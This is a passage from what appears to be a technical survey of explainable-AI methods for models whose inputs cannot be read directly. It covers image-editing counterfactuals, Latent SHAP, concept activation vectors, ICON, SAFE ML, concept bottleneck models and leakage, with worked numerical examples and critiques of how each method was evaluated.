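Better training may not remove entanglement, because the properties are correlated in the data. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two ways of editing celebrity faces. The first forces the requested change. It changed the classifier's decision about 75 per cent of the time, but it pasted facial hair onto women's faces and left visible flaws. The second allows only combinations that are common in the dataset. When used to make a face male, it removed make-up but kept the hair length, and it did not add beards to women. A score computed with the first method may therefore reflect how the classifier responds to an unnatural image, while a gender score computed with the second includes the effect of make-up. This trade-off will arise repeatedly in explanations that combine features from two random people, because the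 resulting combinations are often unusual.

The attributes that an editing network can change also leave out a great deal, such as pose, lighting and background. De Mijolla and colleagues grouped everything left out into one feature called "unlabelled". To vary it, they took a photograph of a different person and used the network to give that person the original's labelled attributes. Grouping the remaining influences this way accounts for the whole prediction but doesn't separate their effects. For one man classified as attractive, "unlabelled" contributed much of the prediction, and the explanation gave little indication of why.

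### Newer generators

Image editors that follow written instructions now let an explainer ask for almost any change in plain words. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, tested whether three recent editors changed only what the instruction mentioned. They gave each editor 84 portraits and 20 instructions that did not mention race or skin colour, such as showing the person as a doctor or in a wheelchair. Two AI models judged the 5,040 results and found lighter skin in 62 to 71 per cent of them, depending on the editor. The rate was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black people and 44 per cent for White people.

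Human raters saw less lightening than the AI judges did in the same images. On a scale where 3 means no change and 5 is the lightest, their average scores were about 3.2, compared with about 3.5 to 3.6 from the AI judges, though the raters also found a difference between racial groups. Even a slight shift matters if the editor serves as an inverse map, because the score for "doctor" would then include the effect of lighter skin. The editors also sometimes barely made the requested change. In an explanation, a feature that the editor fails to change would score close to zero however much the model relied on it.

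One response is to check every edit and discard the bad ones. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used human checkers, who followed guidelines covering ten facial attributes. For text, *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) uses a language model. In its example, the model rewrites a description of a mushy, bright orange papaya so that the fruit is firm. It then relabels the text and accepts the edit only if the softness has changed and at most a set number of other properties have. This check depends on accurate labels, and a language model that misses a side effect when writing may miss it again when checking.

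*LIBERTy* (2026) handles side effects by specifying in advance which ones should occur. It starts from an explicit model of which concepts cause which, changes one concept, computes the resulting changes in the others and has a language model write the corresponding text. Running the model being explained on the new text gives the effect of the change. This includes the effect of any resulting changes in other concepts, so it is a different quantity from a score computed with everything else held fixed.

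Generators can also help find features that nobody thought to include. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent that proposes what an image model might rely on, then generates and edits pictures to test each idea. The agent first concluded that one model recognised teddy bears in educational settings, but new pictures did not support this, and it revised its conclusion to children playing with the bear. It also found that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on pedestrian crossings to detect pedestrians. The agent produces descriptions rather than importance scores, but an explainer could use those descriptions to choose surrogate features.

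*DEPICT* (Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues, 2024) explains a classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset. It takes captions such as "2 person, 1 couch", shuffles one concept among them, generates new images from the captions and measures how much worse the classifier does. The researchers set out two tests that the generator should pass before anyone trusts the scores. The classifier should perform about as well on images generated from the original captions as on real ones, and shuffling one concept should leave the others unchanged, which a separate classifier checks.

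Jabbour and colleagues built classifiers whose reliance on each concept they knew and correlated it with the scores:

| Classifiers | DEPICT | LIME | Grad-CAM heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Indoor scenes, one dominant concept | 0.73 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Scenes, many concepts | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

LIME and Grad-CAM score regions of an image, so Jabbour and colleagues had to convert their results into concept scores by measuring how much the highlighted regions overlapped each object. This conversion puts both methods at some disadvantage. In the last row, the difference between DEPICT and LIME is well within the margin of error. Only three of the six classifiers passed the first test.

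The tests were also useful with chest X-rays. Jabbour and colleagues trained three pneumonia classifiers to rely heavily on the patient's age, sex or body mass index. Shuffling sex in the captions reduced the performance of the classifier that relied on it from perfect to little better than guessing, and the other two also did much worse. The generated X-rays passed the first test, but shuffling the captions also changed how well the separate classifier recognised lung opacity and lung lesions, which are signs of disease. Jabbour and colleagues could therefore conclude that the classifiers used age, sex and body mass index in some way, but they could not tell how much of each drop was due to them. Latent SHAP avoids such side effects by not using an inverse map.

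## Surrogate features that can be computed but not reversed

A program can calculate a photograph's average brightness, but it cannot recover the photograph from that number, because countless pictures are equally bright. Most useful summaries can't be reversed either, because they stay short enough to read by leaving out details that an inverse map would need. Bitton and colleagues observe that summaries that aggregate or abstract will probably give many different inputs the same value. Their method, Latent SHAP, needs only a forward map from raw inputs to surrogate features, so it can use surrogate features that no program can turn back into raw inputs. However, it computes its scores by averaging over cases with similar surrogate features, which can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses.

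### What a summary cannot explain

Suppose the only surrogate feature for the loan model $f=3u-2v$ is the total of income and debt, $u+v$. An applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 2 has the same total as an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 1, but the model gives the first −1 and the second 4. An explanation that uses only the total must give both applicants the same number. If the two are equally common, the number with the smallest squared error is the average, 1.5, which is wrong by 2.5 for each applicant. More data would not help, because the total is the same for both.

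The total does not have a definite effect on the prediction. Raising it by one unit adds 3 to the model's output if the increase comes from income, subtracts 2 if it comes from debt, and adds 0.5 if it is split equally between them. A developer could write an inverse map that always chose one of these options, but the score would then depend on that choice.

In general, let $T$ be the forward map, now without an inverse. The best estimate of the model's output from the surrogate features $s$ is the conditional average

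$$m(s)=\mathrm{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid T(x)=s\bigr]$$

which is the model's average prediction over all cases with those surrogate features. "Best" here means having the smallest average squared error. The error that remains comes from a standard result in statistics:

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(x)\bigr)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(m(T(x))\bigr)+\mathrm{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(x)\mid T(x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The left side is the total variation in the model's predictions. The term $\mathrm{Var}(m(T(x)))$ is the part the surrogate features can account for. The remaining term is the variation among cases that have the same surrogate features, and no explanation that uses only those features can account for it.

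For the loan model, the split is easy to see after rewriting the formula as

$$3u-2v=0.5\,(u+v)+2.5\,(u-v)$$

If income and debt are independent and each has a normal distribution with the same mean and a variance of 1, the difference $u-v$ is independent of the total. The model's average output for a given total is half that total. This average accounts for 0.5 units of the model's variance, which is 13 units, leaving 96 per cent unexplained. If the correlation between income and debt is 0.8, their difference varies less, and the unexplained share falls to 74 per cent. The unexplained share depends on the population even when the model is the same, so it has to be measured on the cases the explanation is meant to cover.

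The information lost in computing surrogate features matters only if the model treats cases with the same surrogate features differently. A model that computed $2(u+v)$ would depend only on the total, so the total would explain every prediction perfectly, even though nobody could work out an applicant's income from it.

LIME's features for tabular data cannot always be reversed. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) gives an example in which a numerical column is split into four ranges and the case being explained falls in the second. The first range contains one class and the third and fourth contain another, but LIME treats all three as "off", so "off" does not identify the range a value came from.

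### Whether LIME and SHAP need an inverse

LIME and SHAP have to turn each perturbation into something the model can run on, but the surrogate features don't have to contain enough information to do this alone. Lundberg and Lee point out that the map back to raw inputs is specific to the case being explained, so the surrogate features may hold less information than the original input. Bitton and colleagues therefore overstate what the two methods need when they argue that neither can explain unreadable inputs in readable terms unless the user supplies an invertible transformation.

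LIME might describe an altered three-word sentence as 1, 0, 1, where the 0 means that the second word has been deleted. Those digits could describe any three-word sentence, but LIME still has the original and can delete its second word. It can remove patches of a photograph in the same way. It cannot do this for "smiling", because removing part of the image does not show the same face without a smile. Someone who wants a score for smiling needs either an image editor that can change the expression or a method that does not have to produce the altered face.

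For tabular data, Sokol and colleagues had already proposed running the model on ordinary rows and converting those rows to readable features afterwards. Latent SHAP also runs the model only on raw inputs, but it aims to produce Shapley values.

### How Latent SHAP works

Kernel SHAP needs the model's prediction for combinations of features taken from two cases. Without an inverse map, the model can't run on a combination of surrogate features. Latent SHAP instead estimates the prediction from inputs that the model has run on and that have similar surrogate features. The procedure has eight steps:

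1. Draw background cases from the model's training data, in the form of raw inputs.
2. Apply the forward map to obtain their surrogate features.
3. Combine the case being explained with each background case, taking some features from one and the rest from the other. Do this separately for the raw inputs and for the surrogate features.
4. Run the model on the combined raw inputs and apply the forward map to them. Each of these reference cases now has a prediction and a set of surrogate features.
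5. Measure how close each combination of surrogate features from step 3 is to each reference case.
6. Estimate the prediction for each combination as a weighted average of the reference cases' predictions, with more weight on closer cases.
7. For each group of surrogate features taken from the case being explained, average these estimates over the background cases. This gives the group's payoff, $v(S)$.
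8. Fit a weighted linear model to the payoffs, as Kernel SHAP does, and read off the importance scores.

The estimate in step 6 is

$$\hat f(s)=\sum_i w_i(s)\,f(z_i),\qquad w_i(s)=\frac{e^{\pi(s,\,T(z_i))}}{\sum_k e^{\pi(s,\,T(z_k))}}$$

where $z_i$ is a reference case, $\pi$ measures closeness, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Suppose the method needs the loan model's output for an income of 1 and a debt of 1, and has three reference cases. The weights here are made up for illustration:

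| Income | Debt | Model's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| −1.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 | 0.05 |

The estimate is 0.45 × 1.6 + 0.50 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.82. With an inverse map, running the model on this combination would have given the exact answer, 1.

Latent SHAP avoids the side effects of image editors, but its reference cases can also be strange. Combining the raw inputs of two photographs mixes their pixels, and both the model and the forward map must then process the mixture.

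Averaging also pulls the estimates towards the middle of the reference cases' predictions. No estimate can fall outside the range of those predictions, so the method cannot reproduce an extreme response to a combination that no reference case resembles. As a result, the scores add up to the difference between two estimates, and the estimate for the case being explained may differ from the model's actual prediction.

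The strength of this pull depends on the scale of $\pi$. Bitton and colleagues suggest a closeness measure like LIME's, which lies between 0 and 1, so the formula above would give a perfect match at most $e$, or about 2.7, times the weight of the most distant case. If 10 of 1,000 reference cases matched perfectly and the rest were very distant, the 10 matches would together receive less than 3 per cent of the weight. The estimate would be close to the overall average whatever the surrogate features were. Multiplying the closeness by a large constant before computing the weights would avoid this, but a user would have to choose the constant.

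### Tests of Latent SHAP

Bitton and colleagues first tested the method on a problem for which they could calculate the correct scores. They drew 1,000 cases with eight correlated variables and assigned each case to class 1 if the sum of the first four variables exceeded the sum of the last four. A logistic regression trained on half the cases classified 98.2 per cent of the others correctly. The forward map was PCA with all eight components, which can be reversed exactly. They could therefore use the inverse with Kernel SHAP to compute reference scores, and they ran Latent SHAP without it.

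With 200 background cases, Latent SHAP's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the reference scores over 500 test cases. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers. It is 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites.

A cosine similarity of 0.93 still allows serious errors. The correct scores for the loan applicant were +3 for income and −4 for debt. An explanation with +3 and −2 would have a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the correct scores, even though it makes income the more important feature and changes the total from −1 to +1. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the scores, so it would not change if averaging shrank all of them by the same proportion.

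The researchers then added random noise to the surrogate features to simulate an inaccurate forward map. With more than 100 background cases and noise below 15 per cent of each feature's standard deviation, the average similarity was between 0.78 and 0.90. It fell further as the noise increased, though more slowly with more background cases.

Latent SHAP did far better than a baseline that computed SHAP scores for the raw inputs and then applied the forward map to those scores. But this baseline is the invalid shortcut from the loan example, where it gave both features the wrong sign and its scores had a cosine similarity of −0.92 to the correct ones. Almost any sensible method would beat it, so the comparison is weak evidence for Latent SHAP.

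Using PCA also limits the test. PCA with all its components loses no information, so two cases with different raw inputs always have different surrogate features. The experiment therefore shows that weighted averages can replace an inverse map when one exists, but not how well they work when the surrogate features leave out something the model uses, which is the situation Latent SHAP was meant for.

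The second experiment had no inverse map. It used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. Bitton and colleagues trained one neural network to predict the label "attractive" and another to predict the other 39 attributes, such as smiling, arched eyebrows and wearing a hat. The second network was the forward map. The attractiveness network had an F1 score of 78.5 per cent and the attribute network one of 82.7 per cent. (An F1 score combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of true positives that it finds.)

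The explanations were easier to read than coloured pixels. Faces classified as attractive usually had high positive scores for a few attributes, while faces classified as unattractive had small negative scores for many. The results depended on the number of background cases. For one photograph, high cheekbones ranked seventh with a score of −0.04 when there were 50 background cases, but was not in the top nine when there were 150. The researchers judged the explanations by inspecting examples and did not test whether the explanations helped users understand the classifier.

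As a check, Bitton and colleagues compared the scores over many photographs with correlations in the dataset's labels. Heavy make-up was positively correlated with attractiveness and received positive scores when present, while being male was negatively correlated and received negative scores. But these correlations come from how people labelled the photographs, not how the network classified them. A method that ignored the network and reported the correlations would also have passed this check. The agreement makes the scores plausible, but it isn't evidence that the network uses make-up.

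Three years later, Malach, Meiseles and colleagues (2025) published a fuller account of Latent SHAP, *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations*, in the journal *Machine Learning*. They measured the fidelity of its explanations on artificial data and on dSprites, a set of images of white shapes that de Mijolla and colleagues had also used.

Malach and colleagues also applied the method to image classification, language and cybersecurity tasks. The models included neural networks, large language models and ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. These experiments show that the method can run on many kinds of model. However, no inverse map was available for these tasks, so there were no exact scores to compare the method's scores with, and the fidelity results come from the two controlled datasets.

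### Credit for features the model does not use

Suppose a model's output is an applicant's standardised debt, $f=v$. The model never receives the applicant's income, but in the data the correlation between income and debt is 0.8. If income is the only surrogate feature, a regression of the model's output on standardised income will have a slope of 0.8. An applicant whose income is one standard deviation above average would get a score of +0.8 for income, even though income has no effect on the model's output.

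The usual measure of fit would not expose this error. Income accounts for 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variation in the model's output, which is a better fit than LIME achieved on scanned documents with any of the four ways of dividing the page. The explanation is wrong about what the model uses, but it predicts the output fairly well because high earners in this population tend to have large debts.

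Adding debt to the surrogate features solves the problem if the forward map measures debt exactly. The regression then gives debt a coefficient of 1 and income a coefficient of 0. If the measurements of debt are noisy, however, income still helps to predict the true debt and so keeps some of the credit. Suppose the noise has half the standard deviation of debt. With $a$ as the coefficient of income and $b$ as that of measured debt, the best fit satisfies

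$$a+0.8\,b=0.8,\qquad 0.8\,a+1.25\,b=1$$

which gives $a\approx0.33$ and $b\approx0.59$. A third of a unit of credit goes to a feature that the model ignores, even though the feature it does use is on the list. The attribute network in the CelebA experiment is a noisy forward map of this kind. If it recognises lipstick less reliably than heavy make-up, for instance, make-up can receive credit that belongs to lipstick.

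Latent SHAP can make the same mistake even with exact measurements if it has too few close reference cases. It then averages over a wide neighbourhood, in which applicants with higher incomes also tend to have larger debts, so the estimate rises with income. With many very close reference cases, the applicants being averaged have nearly the same debt, and the credit for income disappears. Sokol and colleagues recommend linear surrogate models for importance scores only if the features are "reasonably" independent, which facial attributes such as lipstick, heavy make-up and gender are not.

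Researchers disagree about whether credit for a correlated feature is always a mistake. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP's payoff $v(S)$ as the model's average prediction for cases with the known feature values. Filling in the other features with values from unrelated cases is an approximation that assumes the features are independent. The two versions give different scores for an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 2:

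| Payoff | Income only | Debt only | Both | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over cases with the known values | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Unknown values from unrelated cases | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both pairs of scores add up to the model's output of 2. With conditional averages, income gets credit because knowing someone's income helps to predict their debt. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* argues for using conditional averages on the grounds that treating features as uncorrelated can produce incorrect explanations and hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive attributes. For example, a lender might leave race out of a model but include a postcode strongly correlated with it. An explanation that gave race no credit would describe the formula correctly, but it would be little help to someone investigating whether the model disadvantages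 a racial group.

The two versions suit different purposes. An applicant deciding what to change needs to know which features affect the output when everything else stays the same. An auditor may want to know how predictions differ between groups of real people, and a slope of 0.8 for income is a correct answer to that. But the auditor should report it as "applicants with higher incomes tend to get higher outputs", not as "the model relies on income".

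### Concept activation vectors

Another way to manage without an inverse map is to look inside the model. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how a neural network's output responds when its internal numbers move in the direction of a concept, such as stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method for image classifiers. To measure how much stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, a user would:

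1. Collect photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs.
2. Run the network on both sets and record its activations at one layer, that is, the numbers it computes there.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction that crosses the boundary at a right angle, towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate how quickly the network's output for "zebra" would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction.
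5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the output would rise.

If $a(x)$ is the list of activations for photograph $x$, $g$ is the part of the network that turns them into the output for "zebra", and $c$ is the concept activation vector, the quantity in step 4 is

$$S(x)=\nabla g\bigl(a(x)\bigr)\cdot c$$

If $S(x)$ is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so the score is the same whether stripes have a large or tiny effect. The score also describes a whole class, whereas LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time.

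The change takes place in the activations, so nobody has to produce a photograph with more stripes, but the user needs access to the network's activations and gradients. A bank's customer, or an auditor who can only submit cases and read the outputs, lacks this access. Latent SHAP needs only the model's outputs, and Malach and colleagues present this as its advantage over concept-based methods.

Even a random set of photographs yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs for comparison. They keep a concept only if its average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. This test removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in zebra photographs. In every layer that passed the test, stripes were the most important of the textures they compared.

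They also tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each, then trained four networks on versions in which different proportions of the captions were wrong. They measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture. For cucumbers, the score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the accuracy without captions.

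Fifty crowd workers looked at heatmaps of the important pixels and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to the model. They were right only 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In one example, a network graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For mild disease, TCAV gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The network often mistook mild disease for moderate, and the score gave a likely reason for these errors. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted the network to put less emphasis on these aneurysms in mild cases.

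### Why a network can contain a concept without using it

A concept activation vector points towards whatever distinguishes the example photographs from the random ones, which can include more than the intended concept. Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO". The three most similar showed pinstripes, possibly because the example photographs showed executives in suits. A network that responded only to suits could therefore appear to respond to CEOs.

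The scores can also depend on which layer the user examines. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows inconsistent TCAV scores across layers for several classes of photograph, including car wheels, docks and lionfish. Users who examine different layers might therefore disagree about whether a concept mattered.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes many such failures to testing one concept at a time. If a linear classifier can detect a concept in a layer, the network may be using that concept, or the concept may only be correlated with something else the network uses. This is the same problem as with income and debt, except that it occurs inside the network.

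Their experiments with skin-cancer classifiers show how large the effect can be. They trained a network on photographs in which no melanoma had the round outline of a microscope lens, so the network could not have learned to treat the outline as a sign of cancer. They then examined it with datasets in which they had added the outline to some of the melanoma photographs. As the correlation between the outline and melanoma in these datasets rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear classifier's score for the outline climbed to as much as 12 per cent of the total for all concepts, even though the network had not changed. Two scores based on concept activation vectors fluctuated but stayed high.

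Rane and colleagues found similar results with a timestamp that had appeared in no training photograph. They added it to photographs that also had the microscope outline, and examined a network that had learned to rely on the outline. One version of the concept-vector method attributed about 9 per cent of the total importance to the timestamp. The other attributed 0.5 to 11 per cent to it, depending on the dataset.

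ICON, the method Rane and colleagues propose instead, considers all the concepts together. It divides the variation in a layer's activations into a share for each concept, a share for the outcome the network predicts, and a share that none of these explains. When concepts overlap, ICON assigns the shared variation to the concept that contributes most. It gave both the outline and the timestamp less than 1 per cent in the last two layers of networks that had not learned to use them. When Rane and colleagues trained networks to rely on the outline, its share of the concept total in the final output rose from about zero to 43 per cent as more of the melanoma photographs in the training data contained it.

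In simulated images with known answers, ICON was more accurate than seven other methods in the network's internal layers, but it still made considerable errors. On a scale from 0 (perfect agreement with the correct shares) to 1 (complete disagreement), it scored 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the output, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. At the output, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON, scoring 0.14 against 0.15.

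A large unexplained share can warn a user that the list of concepts is inadequate. The network may use something missing from the list, or it may represent a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't detect. A small share is less informative. If the list included income but not debt, the method could attribute much of debt's effect to income, leaving little unexplained. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) proposes another check, which is that an explanation built from random concepts should have lower fidelity than one built from real concepts. Several earlier fidelity measures fail this test.

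## Building a stand-in model that uses only readable features

The methods described so far keep the original model and restate only the variables used to explain it. A developer can instead train a second model that takes only readable features as inputs. This stand-in only has to be accurate if it will replace the original, but if it is meant to describe the original, it has to reproduce the original's decisions, including the wrong ones. Many experiments measure only accuracy, even though two models can be equally accurate for different reasons.

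### Translating a particle-physics classifier

In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021) looked for information that an image network used and physicists did not. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. A fast-moving W boson, a heavy and short-lived particle, can decay into two quarks and leave a jet with two clusters of energy, whereas a single quark or gluon typically leaves a jet with one. The network was trained to tell W jets from ordinary ones, with a 32 × 32 grid of readings from a simulated detector as its raw input.

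Physicists had already designed summaries of such grids. Faucett and colleagues gave a smaller network six well-known ones: the jet's mass and five measures of how its energy is spread out. They compared the two networks by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen W jet higher than a randomly chosen ordinary jet. The image network had an AUC of 0.9531, and the smaller network had an AUC of 0.9504. The gap of 0.0027 is small, but it is nine times its margin of error.

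Matching AUCs would not show that two classifiers work alike. Take two W jets, A and B, and two ordinary jets, C and D, with these made-up scores:

| Jet | Classifier $f$ | Classifier $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| A (W) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B (W) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C (ordinary) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| D (ordinary) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each classifier ranks the W jet first in three of the four possible pairs, so both have an AUC of 0.75. But $f$ misorders B and C, while $g$ misorders A and C, so they agree on the order of only two of the four pairs.

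Faucett and colleagues call this share the average decision ordering, or ADO:

$$\mathrm{ADO}[f,g]=\Pr\bigl[f\text{ and }g\text{ put }x\text{ and }x'\text{ in the same order}\bigr]$$

where $x$ is a random W jet and $x'$ a random ordinary one. Only the order counts, because a classifier decides by checking whether a score is above a threshold, and stretching the scale of the scores changes no decision. An ADO of 1 means that the two classifiers order every pair alike. Since anyone can turn a classifier's scores upside down, a value below ½ is replaced by 1 minus that value, which makes ½ the lowest possible result. The two classifiers in the example therefore agree as little as any two can.

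The search for missing quantities repeats four steps:

1. Find the pairs that the image network and the current small network order differently.
2. On those pairs alone, measure how often each candidate quantity agrees with the image network.
3. Add the best candidate to the inputs and train a new small network on the true labels.
4. Stop when the small network agrees closely enough with the image network.

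The candidates were 7,545 "energy flow polynomials". Each multiplies the momentum shares of several grid cells by the distances between them, and adds up the result over all combinations of cells. When the search started from the six known quantities, the best candidate was

$$\sum_{a,b,c,d}\bigl(z_a z_b z_c z_d\bigr)^2\,\bigl(\theta_{ad}\,\theta_{ac}\,\theta_{ab}\,\theta_{bc}\bigr)^{1/2}$$

where $z_a$ is cell $a$'s share of the momentum and $\theta_{ab}$ is the distance between cells $a$ and $b$. A particle physicist can interpret this. It is zero unless the jet has particles in at least three distinct directions, so it measures departures from the two-cluster shape of a W jet, and squaring the shares gives most of the weight to energetic particles. Earlier research on W jets had overlooked quantities of this kind.

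| Inputs | AUC | ADO with the image network |
|---|---|---|
| Jet mass alone | 0.898 | 0.807 |
| Six known quantities | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| Those six and the new one | 0.9528 | 0.971 |
| Mass, momentum and seven chosen quantities | 0.9528 | 0.974 |
| Mass, momentum and 486 quantities | 0.9535 | 0.978 |
| Image network | 0.9531 | 1 |

Adding the single new quantity closed the gap in accuracy but hardly changed the ADO, and the two networks still ordered about 3 per cent of pairs differently. Some of this difference may be chance, since two networks trained on the same data seldom match exactly. The small network is also trained on the true labels, so its training gives it no incentive to reproduce the image network's mistakes.

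The new quantity is therefore a plausible explanation for the image network's advantage, but others fit nearly as well. Using the number of particles in the jet instead would have raised the AUC to 0.9525. Faucett and colleagues suggest that the count helps by describing ordinary jets better, while the winning formula describes W jets better.

They also ran the search starting with only the jet's mass and momentum, and it matched the image network's AUC after adding seven quantities. A version that ignored the image network and focused on pairs the small network got wrong never exceeded an AUC of 0.951. Some ordinary jets look exactly like W jets, so even a perfect classifier would misplace them, and this version kept choosing quantities to fix those unavoidable errors. The image network was useful for identifying which errors were avoidable.

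Only the stand-in's inputs are readable. The small network has three hidden layers of 300 units each, so a physicist would still need a method such as SHAP to see how it uses the seven quantities, though each score would at least refer to a named quantity.

### Preparing features for a simple model

Gosiewska, Lubon and colleagues (2019), in *SAFE ML*, wanted the whole stand-in to be readable. They train a black box on a table, use it to recode the columns, and then train a logistic regression or a decision tree on the recoded columns. (They call the black box the "surrogate model", which is the reverse of the usual meaning.)

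For a numerical column $j$, the method first works out how the black box's average prediction varies with that column:

$$\hat f_j(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(\text{case }i\text{ with feature }j\text{ set to }t\bigr)$$

It then looks for values of $t$ where the average prediction changes sharply and splits the column into ranges at those values. For a column of categories, it merges categories that lead to similar average predictions. The simple model receives a 0-or-1 feature for each range or merged category.

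An artificial dataset of 500 cases shows why this can help. The outcome depended on a number between −5 and 5, with jumps at −3 and 2.5, and on a column whose 40 categories fell into three groups. Ordinary logistic regression cannot represent a jump, and got 73.6 per cent of cases right. The black box, a set of boosted decision trees, got 96.0 per cent. SAFE ML split the number into three ranges and almost recovered the three groups. With these new features, logistic regression got 97.6 per cent. The simple model can beat the black box because it has far fewer parameters to estimate from the same data.

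Gosiewska and colleagues then compared the models on six classification datasets, two of them artificial, using two kinds of simple model and two measures of performance. The simple model did better with the recoded columns than without them in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and with them it did better than the black box in 14. On three of five regression datasets, the recoded linear model did better than the black box. On the other two, about the energy efficiency of buildings and the hydrodynamics of yachts, the black box did much better.

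These results overstate how well the method works. The researchers used a single split into training and test data, tried 25 values for the setting that controls the number of ranges, and kept the one that did best on the test data. The datasets are also small. On one of them, accuracy rose from 84.2 to 86.8 per cent, which is consistent with one more correct answer in a test set of 38 cases.

SAFE ML also considers one column at a time. If a black box multiplies two independent columns that both average zero, its average prediction stays at zero whatever value either column takes, so SAFE ML finds no points at which to split them. More importantly for unreadable inputs, it only divides up the columns it receives. With the anonymised card payments, it could produce a feature such as "V7 is above 1.2", which is no easier to understand than V7.

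### Concept bottleneck models

When the raw inputs are pixels, someone has to supply the readable features. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an old way of doing this inside the model. A network $g$ predicts named concepts from the raw inputs, and a second model $f$ predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so the output is $f(g(x))$. This makes the forward map $g$ part of the model. An importance method can run $f$ on any combination of concepts, so it does not need an inverse map.

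The two parts can learn in three ways. Independent training fits $f$ to the true concepts. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to $g$'s predictions. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

$$L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{concepts}}$$

where each $L$ measures error and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. All three require training data in which people have labelled the concepts.

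Koh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, based on ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second was distinguishing 200 species of bird, based on 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Model | Knee x-rays: typical error in grade | Birds: share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
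| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the x-rays, using readable concepts did not reduce accuracy. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training x-rays to match the ordinary network.

A user can also correct the concepts. If the model has mistaken a blemish on the x-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can change that entry and $f$ will give a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, a much larger change than any difference between the models in the table. But when they trained a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, giving it the true concepts made its grades slightly worse, because its "bone spur" score had come to measure something other than bone spurs.

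### Leakage

Researchers call this problem leakage, meaning that a concept score carries information that the concept itself does not. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model had to predict whether a digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and the model should have been right half the time. It was right 69 per cent of the time, even though they had trained the part that predicts the concepts first, without using the odd-or-even labels.

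The extra information was in the exact probabilities. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the score for "is a 4" may be 0.02 for a 9 and 0.001 for a 0. Both scores mean "no", but the second part of the model can use the difference. The score for "is a 4" closely followed the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

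Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues created a task where the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, then gave the model concepts for only two of the numbers. A network that received the true yes-or-no values of those two concepts had an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have contained information about the third number. Leakage also distorts importance scores; in these experiments, one concept appeared to matter more than it did in the rule that generated the answers.

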